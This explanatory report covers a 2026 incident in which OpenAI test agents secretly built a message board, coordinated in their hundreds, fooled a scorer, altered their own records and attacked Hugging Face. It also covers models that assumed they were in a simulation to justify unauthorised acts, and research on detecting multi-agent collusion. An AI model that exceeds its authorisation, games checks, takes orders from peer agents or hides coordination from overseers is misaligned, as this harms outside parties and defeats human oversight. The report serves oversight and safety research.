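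The internal research model seems more sincere in its belief that the system wasn't real, though it was biased too. It had tested whether the internet was real. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while copies of it judged 66% of the evidence from that period that way. It admitted at least some bias every time researchers asked. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning saying that the company was real, it backed off in every rerun.

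Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about whether it had authorisation. When researchers asked whether the company it was attacking was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. After researchers added a record of a long-established business, the model engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

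The agent's belief about permission therefore affected its actions, but it was reckless in rarely checking whether it had permission. It questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none.

Training may also have encouraged the models to assume that they are in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when in doubt is usually right during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was supposedly in a sandbox. Anthropic considers such reasoning worrying even in a simulation, because a model may not be able to tell when it isn't in one. Anthropic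 has since fixed or removed many of the training tasks in which this happened.

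## How agents meant to work alone came to act as a group

Anthropic's models persuaded themselves to exceed their limits without help, while OpenAI's agents also had help from one another. OpenAI had meant them to have no contact, but between July 8 and 13, 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and divided up work. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the rest.

### How separate runs became connected

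The runs shared a package store, where agents could notice traces of one another's activity. According to OpenAI, agents began using the store to communicate during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and agents kept adding their own. Within two weeks, agents were reaching the internet partly by using information they had passed to one another.

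When OpenAI rebuilt the store on July 6, the messages disappeared, but the models kept what they had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the earlier message board was in use. Agents running on that model started communicating again on July 8, a day after testing resumed. Wijk and colleagues found two new boards from that day. The main one began at about 23:00, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. The agent didn't know about the other board, which was about five hours older. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the main board apparently thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and didn't realise its own message had prompted them.

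A controlled experiment suggests that agents can start using one another's work with very little encouragement. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a data store that the prompt presented as part of the agent's own workspace. Nothing told the agents that others existed. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another the digits of 659838 (39). Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but had only its own number.

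When the agents shared a store, both members of the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials. A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50. In both versions, the pair never succeeded when each agent had a private store that worked the same way, so success depended on sharing the store.

Whether agents used the shared store depended on a short instruction in the prompt to check their workspace again before submitting. In all 50 trials with that instruction, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read something another agent had written. Without it, this happened in one trial of 50, and the second version gave the same result. The agents still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but not after the others had written to it.

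For two agents to connect in this way, one has to leave something useful and the other has to look afterwards. OpenAI's tests made both likely, because tens of thousands of agents could use the same store and some kept working for days. The experiment made a useful entry easy to recognise, though, because both halves of the problem used the same labels. It also doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate, since an agent could have mistaken another's result for its own earlier work. OpenAI's agents clearly did mean to communicate, because they addressed one another by name and one wrote "We've found other agents!" when it found the board.

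### How large the group was

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the main board, which is about 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and less if it launched more. By the end of July 13, they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. In more than half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, agents shared information or ideas, and in over a quarter they asked questions or made requests. Only about 5% dealt mainly with plans, assignments, holds and vetoes. The agents had also largely taken over the part of the store that held the board. Fewer than 5% of the entries there that weren't messages looked like ordinary use of a package store.

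Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, roughly 700 (58%) took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the total presumably includes some whose runs had ended before the attack began. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one agent showed that Hugging Face's servers could be made to return internal files, and nearly all were involved within hours of that discovery.

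These figures include any agent that did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some agents contributed only briefly, and the figures don't mean that 700 agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%. Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents on the board (122 of the 1,196 transcripts that the investigators obtained by searching for agents that had used the board). If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about 29% of Sol's agents on the board joined the attack (35 of 122), compared with about 62% of the research model's. Sol's agents may therefore have been less prone to join. This estimate is rough because Wijk and colleagues apply the 5% to activity rather than agents in their summary, and because the two models'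 agents may have been on the board at different times.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over 898 tasks, each task had about 22, so it is not very surprising that two of them found the same board. The founder sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer took over the search for a way to fool the benchmark's scorer.

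One agent became the board's main coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. On July 9 it sent roughly 20% of all assignments on the board. By July 11, when other coordinators were running the attack on Hugging Face, its share had fallen to about 5%. Agents that received work from it often passed parts of that work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

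The agents also developed rules for shared work, with mixed results. In one team, a file that the others depended on disappeared, and the agent responsible for it didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long the team had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Elsewhere, an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

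Orders alone don't explain why so many agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents. It tagged only 25 as acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The group resembled a volunteer project with energetic organisers more than a chain of command. Agents may still have given requests from the board more weight than they deserved. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this could come from training in which agents had to collaborate, but the investigation didn't cover this.

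Some agents treated the board as an authority. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. In another case, an agent that found a private key in logs called for urgent containment, but sent the message to the board.

In the most unusual form of delegation, agents risked their own runs. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into experiments that could make them fail their tasks. One recruit, which still had a very large budget, worried about throwing away its chance, but after others urged it on, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, and it apparently gave in. During one series of risky experiments, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. No more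 than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

Many volunteers were giving up less than this suggests, because they had already seen their flag by an illegitimate route and expected to fail for it. An agent that thought it still had something to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before submitting because of the risk to its score. Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agent that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

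### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a very long run. Agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, but never managed to replace the real ones with them. They learned part of how the scorer worked, developed tools for altering the records of their own actions, and maintained a shared route to the internet.

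The clearest example is the agents' work on the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, and the agent was shut down on submitting, so a lone agent couldn't study the scorer however long it worked. In the group, an agent could leave a program running that reported to the board after the agent had stopped. Early attempts showed only that something had read the flag, but on July 11 one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. At least half a dozen agents had helped prepare that attempt.

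The case is weaker for the other milestones, because nobody compared the group with a lone agent given the same total budget. Wijk and colleagues add that they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some of the joint work rested on guesses. After several agents' containers reset unexpectedly, one agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come and told a team to prepare. The main coordinator had agents search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the test's target programs, and they found none. Agents working alone also waste time on bad ideas, but a bad idea shared on the board could occupy dozens of agents.

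In another experiment, communication helped some models much more than others. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions and asked each copy to predict their outputs. Each copy could test each function only eight times, so pooling results could give the five copies up to 40 observations per function. The prompt mentioned a message board but included no instruction to use it and no mention of the other agents.

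Only three of the 13 models improved much when they had the board. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.63 without it and 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero earns 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Astra posted more messages than Argon but gained much less, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much they help. OpenAI's agents also had a harder problem, because combining observations of a function reveals more about it, whereas pooling failed attempts at an impossible task doesn't make it possible.

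### Where the collaboration came from

OpenAI trains its frontier models to work in small teams. A model can start a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training generalised. Because collaborating through the tool had worked well, agents began to look for ways to collaborate without it.

OpenAI's search of past training gives this some support. In rare cases, agents used improvised channels even though the official tool was switched off. Often an agent had first left a note in a shared system for its own later use or as a test. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and replied. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run behind the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing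 on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

The rise fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish that the official tool caused it. The research model was in training while agents were already using the package store to communicate, so it could have learned the habit there. Growing capability may also explain part of the rise, as with the rise in cheating. OpenAI would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, to separate these explanations, and it describes no such comparison.

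Other companies' models also communicate without being told to. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, at least one model from each of the five developers tested did so. The number of messages per run ranged from about 35 for Astra and 29 for Argon to none for Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Models that did better alone tended to post more. Those that benefited from the message board posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and least when they could run the most tests themselves. OpenAI's agents likewise turned to one another mainly when they were stuck.

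However, using a board that the prompt offers is hardly misconduct. A variant of the experiment came closer to OpenAI's case. The researchers removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, supposedly from another agent, asking for data. Frontier models responded even though the instructions didn't mention the folder or any other agents. A model may therefore need only one message to start communicating, and among tens of thousands of agents, at least one is likely to send such a message.

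Agents also acted as a group outside the package store and hacking tests. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents had been given web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their sandbox restrictions. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, which suggests but does not prove that they were. The researchers who found the posts believe that this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If the agents were OpenAI's and the two groups were separate, closing one channel would have done little to reduce the agents' tendency to work together.

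### How far to trust the account

Most of what is publicly known about the group's organisation comes from Wijk and colleagues. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. Their first main set of 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the set.

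The set of transcripts is nearly complete for agents that used the main board but leaves out the far larger number that never used it. This makes it hard to say why one agent joined and another with the same task didn't. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had altered, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

The three investigators couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. Sol made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents' behaviour seem more innocent, or their coordination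 more impressive, than it was. They can't rule out that it misled them deliberately, since other copies of Sol had joined the attack.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of messages and agents on the board come from fairly simple searches, so they are probably close to correct. The count of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The description of coordinators, recruiters and teams depends even more on Sol's judgement, although the investigators read many of the messages themselves.

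Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the internal research model. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They therefore couldn't rerun the incident with one detail changed, as Anthropic could with its own incidents, to test whether the model's agents would have attacked Hugging Face if, for example, no other agent on the board had been doing so.

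OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld details of budgets and the model's training. The investigators took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They acknowledge that they tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

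The restriction to July 7 to 13 may be the most serious limitation, because it leaves out the months in which the habit developed and what happened afterward. After July 13, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages. Most of the first group's runs had already ended. Wijk and colleagues saw these later messages in the data but didn't investigate them.

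## Why monitoring single agents missed the group

An OpenAI agent left the first known message for other agents on May 12, 2026. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on July 20, 69 days later. During that time, several teams at the company each saw part of what the agents were doing. Some of the delay arose because a monitor that checks agents one at a time can't detect what they do together. But many of the runs were alarming on their own, and staff had correctly interpreted some of the signs two weeks before the attack.

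### What a monitor can see

Monitors review different units of activity. Codex's optional reviewer model judges one risky tool call at a time, before it runs. A transcript monitor judges a whole run, and security software typically watches a machine or its network traffic. Someone who reviews single actions may see an agent download a file but not know why. Reviewing the whole run shows the reason, but not what other agents were doing at the time.

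Some harms result from many runs combined. The package store went down on July 4 under the activity of many agents, and the same requests from one agent might have caused no trouble. In other cases, one agent's actions enable another agent to cause harm. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected rows of a Hugging Face dataset using a credential from the message board. Its transcript shows it using the credential, but the theft of that credential appears in another agent's transcript.

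A harm can also consist of a pattern across agents. Suppose two agents are meant to decide independently, and each chooses between two suppliers ten times. Each picks each supplier about half the time, so neither record looks unusual on its own. Someone would have to compare the records to discover that the choices matched all ten times, which would happen by luck with a probability of 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand.

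Let x₁, …, xₙ be the records of n runs. A per-run monitor scores each record separately as f(xᵢ), while a combined monitor computes one score g(x₁, …, xₙ) from all of them. If an honest group and a harmful one produce the same individual records and differ only in how those records relate, every choice of f gives both groups the same scores, but a suitable g can tell them apart.

This argument applies only when the individual records look the same. OpenAI's agents often wrote about the board and about one another, so a single transcript could reveal that a group existed but still give a misleading picture of what it was doing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline,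 and the first one continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" The first agent's transcript records an authorisation, but checking whether the sender had any right to give one requires looking at the sender's run.

A model reviewing transcripts made a similar mistake during the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues asked it to re-examine an agent that had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The model suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

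### The warnings from May to July

The table shows what people at OpenAI saw at each stage, based mainly on the company's own account.

| Date | Who saw it | What they took it to mean | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12: first message | Nobody, as far as is known | | Anyone checking what agents left in the store |
| Around May 26: board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not public | Word to the leaders who handle incidents |
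| June 27: security alert | On-call responders | A test was using the store as a message board and a route through the network, but could continue | Apparently, the discovery that agents had become administrators of the store the day before |
| July 4–5: outage, then an alert | Incident responders and their leaders | Someone had broken into the store | The leaders' knowledge of the board |
| July 7: tests resume | Staff running the tests | The fixes were sufficient | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
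| July 19: security alert | Security responders | Unusual use of accounts linked to the store | Any sign of a connection to Hugging Face |
| July 20: the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were behind the attack | |

The first message came during training. OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought in many training runs of its most advanced models, but it doesn't say whether this run was one of them. Its investigators later found that agents had been writing files to the store since April 20.

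Failing to act on the May sighting may have done the most harm. Agents were using the board while OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack, so an earlier response might have kept that model from learning to use the board. WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the board apparently hadn't told the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson only repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

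On June 27, the alert was about agents scanning the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other systems. The July attack began in nearly the same way. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders were advised to let the test continue. Perhaps an alert about hacking seemed less worrying because the agents were taking a hacking test.

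The outage led to a stronger response. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, treated the problem as a break-in at one service and rebuilt the store, keeping a copy of its old contents. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about it. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now", according to WIRED.

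Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud during those five and a half hours.

If we count the first compromise of Hugging Face from July 11, when one of its servers first returned internal information to an agent, the 69 days divide as follows:

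14 + 32 + 14 + 8 + 1 = 69.

Staff first saw agents using the board 14 days after the first message. The June alert came 32 days later, and the first compromise 14 days after that. The next alert came eight days after the compromise, and OpenAI found the link a day later. For 55 of the 69 days between the first message and that discovery (about 80%), someone at OpenAI had already seen agents using the board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company learned of the attack about a week after it ended.

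### Missing data, uncombined data and warnings not acted on

OpenAI was missing surprisingly little of the data. It had the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the store. But the transcripts didn't record when each action took place, which makes it harder to tell which agent influenced which. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Until the rebuild, many runs shared one credential for the store, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. OpenAI also couldn't see what was happening on Hugging Face's servers.

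A larger problem was that nobody combined what different teams knew. In May, one team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. In June, another connected the board to a hacking test, and in July a third found that an intruder controlled the store. Together, these observations would have shown agents using the same kind of channel for weeks, in training as well as testing, while their access grew. That should have raised doubts about whether rebuilding the store would solve the problem, because the models could start again.

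OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. But someone first had to realise that the board mattered, and the people who knew about it in June apparently saw no reason to investigate it further.

The way OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI recalls in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team usually asks how an intruder got in and how to close the hole. It may not ask why agents from separate tests are helping one another, which is more a question for the people who train the models.

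The June alert was different because responders had the main facts and still advised against stopping the run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes a failure to act on warnings as well as a failure to notice them.

Months before the attack, two employees also emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. If this account is right, at least some executives knew about the monitoring gap and accepted it to meet a deadline.

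### Whether better monitoring of each run would have been enough

There is a good case that someone reading the transcripts could have caught the problem without a theory of groups. Agents wrote openly about stolen credentials and about attacking a company unrelated to their task, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means by early July 10 at the latest. In a separate experiment, the Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

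OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve how its monitoring recognised this kind of behaviour. It also gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary ExploitGym runs, in which an agent's job is to attack software. But the transcripts were so explicit that a per-run monitor would probably have caught at least some of the activity in time.

An alert wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack, though. OpenAI had an accurate alert on June 27, and the test continued. Even if staff had stopped that run, the models would have kept what they had learned in training, and the July tests might well have gone ahead. The responders needed to know how many agents were involved and how long they had been communicating before they could see that stopping one run wasn't enough. A per-run monitor doesn't show this unless someone combines its results.

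Shutting down each suspicious run also wouldn't have removed what it left in the store, such as the stolen signing key that agents used in a later test.

A monitor that checks only whether each agent misbehaved can discard useful evidence about other agents. One agent read on the board that others were running code on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and refused to join. A monitor might correctly clear that run because the agent's own behaviour was fine, even though the transcript contained a report of an ongoing attack.

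Combining alerts can help even when each one is unreliable. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If all of them are honest, it raises about 200 alerts. Now suppose 700 agents are taking part in an attack and the monitor catches only 10% of them. The expected total rises to

19,300 × 0.01 + 700 × 0.10 = 263.

Only about a quarter of the flagged agents are attackers, so checking a single alert would usually turn up a false alarm. But if false alarms are independent, their number normally varies by only about 14 either way, so an excess of 63 would almost never happen by chance. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because one broken tool can make hundreds of honest agents behave strangely at once. A jump in the total would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that agents were working together.

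The objection is therefore right about how OpenAI could have detected this attack. But responders would still have needed a combined view to judge the scale of the problem and decide what to shut down. The objection also doesn't cover groups whose members' records all look ordinary. OpenAI's incident is weak evidence about those groups because so many of its agents described what they were doing.

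### The case for overseeing populations

Researchers had been concerned about groups of agents before the incident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure that involve more than one agent: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible aims get in one another's way; conflict, in which their aims clash; and collusion, in which they cooperate when they shouldn't. The OpenAI agents' work on fooling the scorer fits collusion, although they also sometimes blocked one another's work.

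The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* likewise treats collusion and cascading failures as properties of whole populations of agents, and warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to them. The foundation wants to fund ways to detect unexpected coordination from incomplete records and to trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegated work, as well as tools that let people explore a population while it is running. Because the document lists research to fund, it is better evidence of what the field lacks than of what already works.

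*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a more concrete proposal, modeled on market regulators. Dedicated overseers with no stake in the agents' task would monitor outcomes, such as prices, bids or use of resources. They would also monitor communication, including messages and changes to shared data and agents' stored memories. An overseer that found suspicious coordination could slow the agents down or call in a person.

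At OpenAI, both kinds of evidence were available in one place. The outage was a sign of unusual resource use, and the board was a large body of writing in a service meant for software packages. By July 19, the part of the store that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders, about 1.2 million of them belonging to messages or shared files. Monitoring the store would have been a much smaller job than monitoring every pair of agents, because the roughly 1,200 agents on the board could form about 1.4 million sender-receiver pairs.

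### How well researchers can detect group failures

Several studies from 2026 measure parts of this problem, mostly in simulations. In *Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and observed what they call unprompted collusion across 19 models. They had a language model judge what the agents said, and they measured how much each pair gained from its actions. Both measures are useful because agents might discuss a plan they never carry out.

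*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor for simulated auctions in which some AI bidders pass information to one another through their internal states as well as text. The monitor looks for unusual activity inside the models and estimates how much one agent's message changes another's bids. The paper reports its accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen case of collusion above a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

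The monitor's score averaged 0.993 with copies of the same model and 0.854 with a mixture of models. This means it ranked an honest case above a collusive one less than 1% of the time with copies, but about 15% of the time with a mixture. The score stayed at or above 0.917 for groups of up to 100 bidders running on the same model.

In the largest auction, which had 100 bidders, the monitor had to check at most 0.202% of the 9,900 (100 × 99) possible sender–receiver pairs, or about 20. These were the scheduled exchanges within the cartel, and an operator facing an unknown group wouldn't have the schedule to narrow the search.

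In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues tested whether such detectors still work in settings they weren't built for. They combined readings of several agents' internal activity and recommend using these alongside transcript review. Collecting every transcript in one place is not always enough to detect collusion. For one type of collusion in their benchmark, even strong Claude models couldn't separate collusive transcripts from honest ones until the researchers showed them a few examples.

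The opposite mistake is reporting collusion where there is none, which the set-up in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) makes easy to examine. A group of agents discusses a decision in public for four rounds and then votes between two options, while a hidden subset may be colluding. After each message, the monitor scores every agent from its words and internal activity. When a score for the group passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and identifies the suspected agents.

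The test also includes honest groups that resemble colluding ones, such as agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel or agents that are told to collude but refuse. A monitor that flags these groups may be detecting private conversation or mentions of collusion rather than collusion itself. The results also depend on whether failed attempts count as collusion. Operators should probably count them, since the same agents may succeed next time.

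Coordination is also hard to establish from real records. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the posts from the German wiki where agents shared answers to their research tasks. Its first analysis looked for agents that had edited the same page at about the same time, and compared the resulting network with randomised data. So strong a pattern would appear in only about one in 2,000 randomised versions (p ≈ 0.0005). The study presents this apparent confirmation of coordination as a cautionary example and identifies four pitfalls in such analyses. One reason for caution is that agents with the same task may visit the same page at the same time without any contact, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

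The detectors that read internal activity need access to the models, which developers have for their own agents but outsiders usually lack. Hugging Face couldn't see the attacking agents' transcripts, let alone their internal activity, and OpenAI couldn't see Hugging Face's servers. The two companies found the connection on July 20 by comparing simpler evidence, such as stolen credentials that appeared in both companies' records.

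## Multi-agent systems in everyday use

Most organisations that run AI agents use them to answer customers, write code, pay invoices and look things up, not to break into systems. The developer's safeguards are usually switched on. This work is still riskier than a security test in one respect, because the agents often need access to real accounts and data, which a test is supposed to keep out of their reach.

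A model's rate of misconduct in hacking tests can't be applied to its work in an accounts department, partly because some tests lower the model's safeguards on purpose (OpenAI, 2026). But ordinary use involves far more runs, so even a much lower rate can produce more incidents. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in 20 of 100 security tests but in only one of every 100,000 ordinary runs. A service that handles ten million ordinary runs a day would then have 100 such attacks a day.

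Misuse of permitted access is especially hard to spot in an office, where an agent may have been asked to send a client's file to an accountant. OpenAI has a monitor for customers' agents that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, an alert means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

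### Six ways for one organisation's agents to fail

In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute published guidance for organisations that run several agents and control all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. It describes six ways in which such a group can fail and illustrates each with an invented example.

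A cascading reliability failure starts with one agent's mistake and grows as other agents build on it. For example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The other agents accept the number without checking it. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks.

Communication between agents can fail even when a message is correct, if the recipient misunderstands it. For example, an agent managing a power grid tells a public-information agent that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The second agent announces that residents can use power normally. They all switch their appliances on, and the substation fails.

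Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same model share a blind spot. A bank might have five such agents check each transaction for fraud and trust the result when all five approve. If each agent missed 10% of frauds independently of the others, only one fraud in 100,000 would get past all five. If they all miss the same 10%, the other four checks add nothing, and one fraud in ten gets through.

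Conformity bias occurs when agents influence one another, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right. For example, if one agent on a panel planning a product launch confidently favours social media, the others may go along with it and leave out trade shows, even though trade shows would have suited the market better.

Agents can also fail to account for what other agents know or are about to do, which Reid and colleagues call deficient theory of mind. For example, a retailer's stock agent and pricing agent both learn that demand for retro game consoles is about to surge. The stock agent places huge orders while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and the retailer is left with a warehouse full of consoles that nobody will buy.

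The last failure comes from conflicting goals. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to avoid tying up cash. When the second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This is the only one of the six examples in which an agent gets around a control, and it does so only because it pursues its assigned goal too narrowly.

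The examples explain how each failure could happen but don't show how often it does. Other researchers have found experimental support for some of the six failures. For instance, Reid and colleagues cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who showed that debates among similar models can converge on the majority view. OpenAI's incident has since provided a real case that resembles conformity bias, in which an agent continued with the attack partly because its peers were doing it.

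Two of the report's assumptions limit how well it fits that incident. The report concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, on the grounds that incompetence was behind most organisations' risks at the time. It also assumes that the agents in a system are designed to interact. OpenAI controlled all its agents, as the report requires, but intended them to have no contact. A company that followed the guidance would have examined the agents it had deliberately connected and might not have thought to look at the rest.

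### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in four stages, with more exposure to the real world at each. The retailer's stock and pricing agents would start by running an imaginary shop in a simulation. In sandboxed testing, they would work under realistic conditions without being connected to real suppliers or customers. A pilot would let them manage a few real products under close human supervision. After full deployment, the company would keep monitoring for both known and new failures. If a stage's results contradict those of the previous one, the company should find out why before going further.

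Testers rely mainly on simulation before deployment, because agents' behaviour depends on what they have already said and done to one another. In simulation, testers can run the same scenario many times, cut a communication link or add a malfunctioning agent. Since a small change in a prompt can change how the whole group behaves, Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a new prompt or tool as effectively a different agent, and they want agents retested after any software update.

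To allow for the difference between simulation and reality, they suggest multiplying the failure rate p observed in simulation by a safety factor n. If agents fail in two of 1,000 simulated runs and the factor is 5, the company should plan for a rate of

0.002 × 5 = 0.01,

or one run in 100. The factor should be larger when the real environment is more complex, but choosing it is a matter of judgement. The formula also breaks down when testers see no failures, since zero times any factor is still zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate in simulation could still be about 1%, so it would be safer to multiply this upper limit instead.

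The later stages can also mislead. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear only once that supervision is reduced. Short tests miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for about two months by the time of the attack.

The recommendation to follow this sequence rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment showing that organisations that follow it have fewer incidents. The sequence also depends on the early stages being properly contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that should have been isolated, so the order of the stages did not protect outsiders.

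### When agents belong to different organisations

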